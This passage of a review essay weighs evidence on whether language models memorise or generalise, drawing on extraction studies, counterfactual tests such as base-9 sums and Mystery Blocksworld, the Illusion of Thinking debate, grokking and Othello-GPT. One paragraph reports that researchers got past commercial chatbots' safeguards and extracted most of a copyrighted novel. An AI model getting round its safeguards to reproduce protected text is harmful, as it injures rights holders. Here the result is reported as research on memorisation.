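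A shallow heuristic can also take very little storage. The last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of each factor, so a table of 10,000 entries gets them right every time, and rough rounding gives the first digit or two. A model that worked this way would get both ends of a ten-digit product right and the middle wrong. Looking up the nearest match also takes little storage, because a model can keep a sample of cases and adjust them.

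Another reply is that the model holds the table in compressed form. How far a table can shrink depends on how much pattern it has. Random digits hardly compress at all, whereas the entire multiplication table shrinks to a page of instructions for long multiplication. A model that had compressed the table that far would contain a procedure for multiplying. The compressed table is therefore a rival explanation only if it is something between a full table and a procedure, and anyone who proposes it needs to specify which inputs it would get wrong.

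Basareh and colleagues tested an intermediate case. In some of their datasets every relation was symmetric, as with siblings: if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A. In others, one relation followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". With 360 or more facts, these datasets fitted into narrower networks than random datasets did. This advantage disappeared when the experimenters tuned only the learning rate and the batch size. Whether a model exploits a pattern or stores each case separately therefore depends partly on its training, so we can't tell which it does from its size.

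Large models also have room to store a great deal of text, as a sceptic can fairly point out. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 77,000 words, or 385,000 bits by Shannon's estimate, which would take up about 107,000 parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 650,000 books of that length if it stored nothing else.

A model's training data is far larger than what the model can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has one bit of storage for every 520 tokens, which contain nearly 2,000 bits of information. Even if it used all its capacity to store text, leaving no room for grammar, it could keep only about one part in 2,000 of its training data.

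In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, models stored small datasets whole. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to predict unseen text better and stored less about individual passages. They suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing is generalisation. The theory is plausible, but they tested it on much smaller models than those behind today's chatbots.

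### Whole books

The usual way to find stored text is to give a model the start of a passage from its training corpus and see whether the model continues the passage word for word. Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization across Neural Language Models* (2023) that this is more likely when the model is larger, the prompt is longer, or the corpus contains more copies of the passage. Those findings came mostly from one family of models, GPT-Neo.

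In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families whose training data are public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Within a family, the memorisation rate rose steadily with model size. Between families, it differed by up to a factor of 100, from nearly 10% for StarCoder, which was trained only on computer code, to a tiny fraction for the first OLMo models. More capable models did not always memorise at a higher rate. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to OLMo 3's larger training corpus.

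Most passages scored close to zero and a distinct group scored 100%, with few in between. In Pythia, an older model family, about three quarters of the memorised passages were highly structured text such as code. The additional passages that bigger models in a family memorised were mainly ordinary prose.

An average rate can hide wide variation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 books and 14 downloadable models. Starting at every tenth character of each book, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. A model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if its probability was above 0.1%.

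Most models had memorised hardly anything of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection the books came from, but it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book, it had at least an even chance of continuing the text word for word. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by an author then suing Meta, the figure was below 0.4%. Starting from a few words of the opening line, Cooper and colleagues got the model to write out the whole *Harry Potter* book with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, though their program had to help it start each new chapter.

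Cooper and colleagues tested whether a model could produce 50 tokens of a novel by chance, using books published after the Llama models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as 10^-13 per cent. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. From one of the books, it could reproduce only famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which it could have learned from anywhere on the web.

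Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counted copies with up to five edits and found passages that a model would almost never reproduce exactly but would reproduce with small changes more than 80% of the time. The older figures therefore understate how common copying is.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against copying their training text, but these do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models on sale in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked to continue the opening of *Harry Potter*, and the researchers recovered 77% and 70% of the book. The other two refused at first. After the researchers got past the safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96% of the book and GPT-4.1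 only 4%. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less of the book.

These results refute the idea that a model keeps only general patterns. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the related point that training compresses some texts far more than others, and a few remain almost intact. The retrieval explanation is correct for those texts, but it should not be extended to everything else the model does, because the same measurements show that the model can recite little of the rest of its training text.

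### What comes out when nobody is trying to extract it

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that ask a model to continue an existing text, such as the first page of a novel. The study used three models with public training data and searched the complete corpora for every stretch of text the models produced.

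The longest stretch that each answer shared with the corpus averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompt was 50 tokens from a training document, and 13 to 18 when it was an everyday sentence that did not occur in the corpus. At most 0.03% of the answers to the everyday sentences were at least 50 tokens long and matched the corpus in full, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% of the answers to the training prompts. Shorter complete matches were more common, but these were mostly stock phrases such as "Thank you!", which a model can produce without copying.

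Leaving the prompt empty had the opposite effect. In three of the four combinations of model and corpus, the models reproduced about as much training text as when they were given the start of a document, or more. Most of it was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports similarly little copying for ordinary web pages. Its models, trained on Portuguese text, generated the second half of a document from the first. In over 99% of cases, the output shared at most six consecutive words with the real continuation.

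A match with the corpus still doesn't prove that the model stored that passage. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares two models, one trained on a particular set of programs and one not. Both reproduced some of the programs, either because much code is predictable or because the second model had trained on near-identical code elsewhere. Only the extra matches from the first model are therefore evidence that it stored those particular programs. Morris and colleagues found that when they trained models on a large enough corpus without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than passages outside the training data.

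### How new is new text?

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues took the opposite approach in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021), measuring how much of the text generated by several models, including GPT-2, did not occur in their training data. The models' text was less novel than human writing in small pieces, such as pairs of grammatically connected words, but at least as novel in the structure of whole sentences. GPT-2 also occasionally copied passages of over 1,000 words. Its new sentences were usually grammatical but quite often made no sense or contradicted themselves.

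Searching a modern training corpus takes more machinery than searching GPT-2's. The index that Barmina and colleagues built for OLMo 3's corpus takes up 52 terabytes, while the model needs about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. In *Evaluating n-gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) built a similar search tool and applied it to the Pythia models. The models' text was less novel than human text for sequences of more than four tokens, but more novel for shorter ones. Larger models produced less novel text, as did models restricted to their most probable tokens. This fits the findings on extraction and is a reason to be cautious about the claim that models become more original as they grow.

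A related tool shows how well a real table would do. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an n-gram model with no fixed length and a corpus of trillions of tokens. The model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts whatever came next there. On human-written text, it gets the next token right 47% of the time. That's a strong result for pure lookup, and it shows how predictable most writing is. But the average is a weak guide, since the other 53% contains most of the tokens that anyone would need a clever model for.

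Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-Gram Statistics*, trained transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia, then compared their predictions with those of a large set of n-gram rules. These rules predict the next token from the last few, and some skip or ignore certain tokens. The transformer's top prediction matched that of a rule 79% of the time on the stories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

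This partly supports the sceptics, because much of what these models do looks like n-gram statistics from the outside. But Nguyen chose the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the transformer did. The transformer must have some mechanism for selecting among the rules, and the rules don't describe it. Most tokens in running text are also easy to predict, so in a page of working that ends in a number, a rule could match every "therefore" and "equals" and miss the number.

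None of these measures can detect a new idea. A chatbot asked to explain in the voice of a pirate why the square root of 2 is irrational may well produce a page with no eight-word phrase that anyone has written before, even though the argument is more than 2,000 years old. Translating or paraphrasing a text, or changing the names in a story, also produces new wording without new ideas. A model can also match existing text without copying it. For example, it may work out a sum and then write "the answer is 85", a sentence that occurs all over the web.

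### Tracing an answer to the documents behind it

One way around this is to ask which training documents made a given answer more likely, whether or not they share any words with it. The most direct method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but doing that for millions of documents would take too much computation. Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating mathematically how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training.

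Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They calculated how training documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens influenced the models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical problems that needed a few steps, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

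For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and were largely different for each question, as we would expect if the model were retrieving answers. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. Many of them showed how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or code. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers.

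This is better evidence than any count of new phrases, because it separates the source of an answer from its wording. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model retrieves stored answers or nearest matches, at least for these problems. If the model found the most similar solved problem and adjusted the result, its answer to each problem should depend on the documents with the closest numbers.

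The study has limits. Influence functions are approximations, and Ruis and colleagues examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the models' training data, so the answers could be in documents they did not examine. The problems were also easy. Most importantly, a model can learn less than the full procedure from a document that demonstrates it, such as a shortcut that works only for small, positive numbers.

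## What happens when a test is changed so that a remembered answer no longer fits?

A remembered answer, or a shortcut that works only for small, positive numbers, can look like a general method until the question changes. Researchers therefore alter a task that models do well and compare the scores on the two versions. They may change only the wording or names in a question, or they may change a rule so that the old answer is wrong but the same method still finds the right one.

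A model that retrieves its answers should see its score collapse on the altered version, while one that has a general procedure should score about the same on both. Most results fall in between, so most of the argument is about what a partial drop means.

### 47 + 38 in base 9

In base 9, the 4 in 47 counts nines instead of tens. There is no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. Column addition works as usual, except that one carries on reaching nine:

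- **Base 10:** 7 + 8 makes fifteen, which is one ten and five. Write 5 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 85.
- **Base 9:** 7 + 8 makes fifteen, which is one nine and six. Write 6 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, so the answer is 86.

A model that recalls the familiar sum will answer 85, and one that ignores the carry will answer 76. The sum has to involve a carry because a sum without one, such as 41 + 32, comes to 73 in both bases, so a correct answer wouldn't show whether the model had recalled it or worked it out.

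Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases and told it to think step by step. To check that it understood the notation, they also asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 got at least 90% of these right in every base. Its accuracy on the sums, in per cent, was:

| Base | Two digits | Four digits | Two digits, after 16 worked examples |
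|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 24.0 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 14.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 8.9 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 9.1 | 88.7 |

The first two columns support the sceptics' view. A model that had learned to carry should not lose 60 points when the carry comes at nine instead of ten. GPT-4 also did better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than on those in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses.

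The last column is harder for them to explain. Sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score in base 9, even though they cannot supply the answers to 1,000 other sums. GPT-4 seems to have had most of what it needed but used it unreliably. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the remaining gap and on how further examples helped less and less.

The GPT-4 they tested dates from March 2023. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison between base 7 and base 10 on eight newer, downloadable models trained to reason at length. Each model had 32 tries at each problem, with 50 problems for each number length from one to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 tries. These results differ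 in operation as well as base, so the change of base may not explain the whole gap. The models also wrote an average of 7,391 tokens per try at base-7 multiplication, with a cut-off at 10,240, so some tries probably ended before the model reached an answer.

The smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, gave the most informative result. It solved 8% of three-digit addition problems in base 7 on the first try and 98% within 32 tries. Such a sum has fewer than 600 possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one about 5% of the time. The model evidently has some way of working out the answer but usually makes a mistake along the way. It never solved a base-7 multiplication problem with seven or more digits.

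### Other changed rules

Wu and colleagues built eleven altered tests, which they call counterfactual tasks. In one, GPT-4 had to work out what short programs would return. It got 73.5% right in ordinary Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0, and 24.8% in an invented dialect that numbers them from 1. When asked whether a chess opening was legal, it scored 87.8% with the normal starting position and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense. When asked for code to draw a house upside down, GPT-4 wrote code that drew it the right way up.

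Problems that were easier in the normal version were usually easier in the altered version too, and models that did better on one version generally did better on the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model. This seems right, and it means that their title poses a false choice between the two.

A recent, similar test suggests that the effect has shrunk but not disappeared. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers asked questions about a database before and after replacing real values with false ones. GPT-5.4-Mini scored the same on both versions when a question required reading a single cell, but it fell from 77.0% to 58.1% on the questions with the longest chains of reasoning. Memory can supply some answers about the real data, so the 77% probably overstates how well the model works through the tables. The 58% is the better measure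 because memory is little help with the false values. GPT-5.4-Mini is the small version of its model, and these figures may not hold for the larger ones.

### A school test written afresh

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training corpus. It is hard to avoid because popular tests are on the web, along with blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. Developers often remove training text that shares long strings of words with a test, but this misses paraphrases.

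The cleanest check is to write a new test of the same kind. GSM8k is a widely used set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8k, without help from language models. In one problem, six shares were bought at $40 each, and the solver must find the price at which Lee should sell them to make $24.

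A lower score on new problems could mean only that they are harder, so Zhang and colleagues matched them to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones.

The largest drop was 8 points, from 43.7% to 35.7%, for the small model Yi-6B-Chat. Several families of models, including Microsoft's Phi, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Scores for the leading models of the time hardly changed. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 82.4%. On tests of this length, differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

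Contamination explains part of the drop in scores. Models that gave the text of GSM8k a higher probability, a sign that they had seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their published training data and showed almost no drop. Developers can also tune a model to a test without showing it the questions, by training it on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

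Zhang and colleagues doubt that the leading models did well because their developers had kept GSM8k out of the training data. Within the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop, and they consider it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen some of the answers.

GSM1k is good evidence that models don't just recall stored answers. Even Phi-2 solved half the new problems, though it scored 6 points lower on them than on the old ones. GSM1k is much weaker evidence against interpolation, because its writers used the old problems as examples and tried to write more like them. It is also nearly useless for testing new models, because GPT-4o was already within seven points of a perfect score in 2024.

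### A reworded exam and a conclusion too far

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on two rewrites of each question by GPT-4o. One rewrite was a plain paraphrase, and the other replaced key names with indirect descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The drop on the indirect versions was 7.0 points overall and 19.8 points in law and ethics. They conclude that a meaningful part of MMLU performance reflects familiarity with the wording.

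The data don't support a conclusion that strong, for several reasons:

- There were only about 17 questions per subject, so a single question moves one model's score in a subject by about 6 points. The study gives no error bars.
- An indirect description adds a step, because the reader has to work out what it refers to. A person who knew the law might drop too. The study reports no human scores and no check by people that the rewritten questions kept their correct answers.
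- GPT-4o improved by 8.9 points on the paraphrases.
- The drop is 7.0 points when averaged by model but 11.5 when averaged by subject. With nearly equal numbers of questions per subject, these figures should agree.
- DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, when guessing gives 25%. A fault in reading its answers seems more likely than the explanation offered, which is an unusual form of memorisation.

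The link to contamination is weaker still. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them with their answers, but they left all 513 out of the rewording experiment, so nobody knows whether the reworded questions were contaminated. They also estimated that contamination adds 4 points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and then by 0.4 rather than measuring it.

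A third experiment hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked the models to restore it, and the study counts 72.5% of the questions as memorised on this basis. But language models learn to fill in missing words from context during pretraining, so without a comparison on newly written questions, it is unclear how much of that figure reflects memory. The study shows that some models are sensitive to wording, notably Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, which both lost about 14 points, but it does not answer the question in its title.

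### New numbers and stray clauses

Researchers can generate a fresh test from an existing one rather than spend months writing it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models' scores generally fell when the numbers changed, and varied from one batch of versions to the next.

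The team then added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The small ones still count, so he has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. With such clauses added, accuracy fell by 65 points for one model and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

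The mistake looks more like a shallow heuristic, such as using every number in the problem, than like memorisation, though people often cite it as proof that models memorise. A model that matched the problem to a familiar one and overlooked the extra clause would get the right answer. Using every number usually works in school mathematics, where nearly every number matters, and a child might well make the same mistake. All these scores predate 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

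### Blocks under other names

Blocksworld is an old planning problem that involves rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues made a version called Mystery Blocksworld that replaces the action names with unrelated words, so picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb". The rules stay the same, and the prompt spells them out. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it doesn't depend on the names.

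GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the renamed ones. This is about as close as any of these tests has come to the collapse we would expect if models were retrieving remembered answers. In a 2024 follow-up with 600 problems of each kind, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. When the names were random strings of letters, it solved 37.3%.

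Newer models have done better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) compares them with conventional planners on eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with obscured ones. With ordinary names, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks, about as many as the well-known planner LAMA, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro still performed well, with plans close to the shortest possible, when the researchers disguised Blocksworld as an abstract graph problem.

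The old result was therefore real, but it did not show a permanent limit. GPT-4 relied on the familiar words, while Gemini 3 Pro evidently doesn't need them. This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro isn't retrieving stored plans, at least for this problem. It could still have learned a method that works for moving blocks and little else.

### Likely answers come easier

*Embers of Autoregression* conjectured that next-word prediction has lasting effects on a model. It therefore predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on a task where likelihood should be irrelevant. It also predicted that a model would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty.

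Shift ciphers can test whether a model's accuracy depends on how common a task is and on how likely its answer is. Moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "cat" into "png". A shift of 13 is common on the internet and a shift of 12, which turns "cat" into "omf", is rare, but anyone who can undo one can undo the other. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

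o1-preview did much better on such tasks but showed the same pattern. As McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, report, its accuracy on the cipher ran from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks almost vanished. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. When the researchers made some of the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i", it again did better on the common version (alphabetical order) than on the rare one (reverse order).

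A preference for likely answers is easy to mistake for retrieval. People reading bad handwriting also rely on what the writer probably meant, so they misread unusual words more often than common ones. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) takes a similar view of how GPT-4 decodes ciphers step by step, describing the process as neither simple memorisation nor pure symbolic reasoning. It considers a procedure that sometimes gets a step wrong, combined with a bias towards probable words. The *Embers* prediction succeeded, and it matters to anyone who wants an accurate copy of an unlikely text, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a procedure.

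### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers can also move a test beyond familiar cases by making a puzzle bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

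Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Many readers took this as proof that the models had never been reasoning.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as his co-author and later described the piece as something of a joke. It still made two serious points. First, models had to write out every move, and the largest puzzles needed more tokens than the models were allowed. Second, the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi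 with 15 disks.

Output limits explain less than they seem to. At roughly ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token allowance holds 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks but not for 13. The reasoning uses the same allowance, which leaves less room for moves, but accuracy had already reached zero by ten disks.

Occasional errors in individual moves explain more of the failures. A solver that knows the right procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time will solve the eight-disk puzzle about 77% of the time, but the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it will almost never solve the ten-disk puzzle. A slightly unreliable procedure would therefore produce a steep fall in complete solutions, so the fall isn't by itself evidence of retrieval. These errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

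In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles and found that each side was partly right. Once they removed the impossible river crossings, models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve it in stages.

One of the original failures remains after these corrections. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had not memorised such crossings because they are rare on the web. But the puzzle of three couples crossing a river is centuries old and its solution is easy to find, so a model that worked by retrieval should have done well on it.

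Later in 2025, MAKER, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It asks a language model for one move at a time, repeats each request, and chooses the move by a vote among the answers. The prompts supply the strategy, so this isn't evidence that the model could discover it. The result does show that a model can apply a rule to a vast number of positions it has never seen if the system catches its mistakes.

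### Would people do any better?

Most people would find 47 + 38 harder in base 9 than in base 10, but that wouldn't show that they had memorised their base-10 sums. People who know a general procedure can still do worse on an unfamiliar version, so a drop in a model's score is not enough to show that it lacks a general procedure.

Wu and colleagues reply that people might do worse in a hurry but could get the altered versions right given time to think and revise. That is plausible, but they did not test anyone. They also concede that some altered versions may be inherently harder. For example, a musician asked for a note from a tune in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step.

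Their reply suggests a better comparison, in which models also get more time. On the acronyms, o1-preview was almost equally accurate on the rare and common versions but used far more tokens on the rare one. Wu and colleagues expect the same pattern in people. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that success can overstate a system's competence and failure can understate it, so both need controls.

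The objection can explain slower or less accurate performance, however, but not a score close to zero from a model that was given the rules and plenty of space to work through the problem. GPT-4's results on Mystery Blocksworld therefore remain good evidence that it lacked a usable planning procedure.

### Once the test is public

An altered test stops being unfamiliar once it is published, because later models can train on it. Mystery Blocksworld's odd vocabulary has been online for years, so a newer model could succeed on the test because it trained on those same problems. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar, has the same problem.

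Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by withholding GSM1k, which they promised to release by June 2025. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so they kept back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. A simpler remedy is to generate new problems for every test. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) similarly replaces Blocksworld's vocabulary with names such as "pred7" and "act3", without telling the model that the names have been scrambled.

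A model can't solve a new problem by recalling a stored answer, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar problems. If that training teaches the model to add in base 9, it has learned a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one, and a test in base 13 would help show how narrow. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues could not know how many base-9 sums were in GPT-4's training data, because OpenAI has not published it. Researchers can check this when they train a model from scratch on text they chose themselves.

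## What do models learn when every relevant training example is known?

If researchers know everything in a model's training data and the model correctly answers a question that wasn't in it, the model can't have looked the answer up. Millière and Buckner describe a simple case in which models trained only on sentences where the verb directly follows its subject still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. Agreeing with the nearest noun would also have fitted all of the training text. This control over the training data usually requires small models and artificial tasks.

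### A table with most of its entries missing

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Addition modulo 113 takes two numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, few enough to write out in a table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the table, about 3,830 sums. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the remaining 8,900 or so rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

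A table of stored sums can't explain the result. Even with the rule that order doesn't matter, it could answer only about 30% of the unseen sums, those whose two numbers had appeared in the opposite order in training.

### Adding by turning a wheel

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network does instead. It in effect represents each number by turning a wheel with 113 marks around its edge, moving a fixed number of marks for each unit, say 14. For 55 that makes 770 marks, which is six full turns and 92 marks. For 71 it is eight full turns and 90 marks. Turning by both amounts leaves the wheel at mark 69, and so does turning it for 13, which is 55 + 71 − 113. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the wheel back to where it started.

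In mathematical terms, the number of marks per unit is a frequency k, and w = 2πk/113 is the corresponding angle. The network first converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Its middle part then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

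With only one frequency, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the correct answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, while the wrong answers 5 and 21 score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. With equal weights, 13 scores 5 and the next-highest answers, 29 and 110, score about 2.6.

A formula that matches a network's behaviour may not describe how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to check. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five made them better. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy didn't change.

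They could then track the procedure during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric circuit formed, but accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. It jumped only in the last phase, when the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, which keeps pushing parameters towards zero during training, probably caused this shift, because the trigonometric circuit can produce the same answers with smaller parameters. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised.

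*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two effects, which they then confirmed. A network that has generalised goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too few examples ("ungrokking"), and a network trained on an intermediate number of examples generalises only partly ("semi-grokking").

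Other studies support this finding. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found representations built from a few frequencies in both transformers and simpler networks, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of procedure in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But networks don't always learn this procedure. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second one, nicknamed "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method above.

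A sceptic can still point out that every number from 0 to 112 occurred in training and that the network can't take 114 as an input. The network learned a real procedure, but one that works only on those 113 numbers. If any new pair of those numbers counts as similar to the training examples, the result is compatible with interpolation.

### A board from lists of moves

Othello has far too many possible games to memorise. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a player has to know the whole position to tell which moves are legal.

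Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never saw a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers then trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%. Different openings can lead to the same position, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so some positions in those sequences had also appeared in training.

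They next tested whether the model represents the board by training a probe, a small separate network, to work out from Othello-GPT's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe's lowest error rate was about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies squares as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

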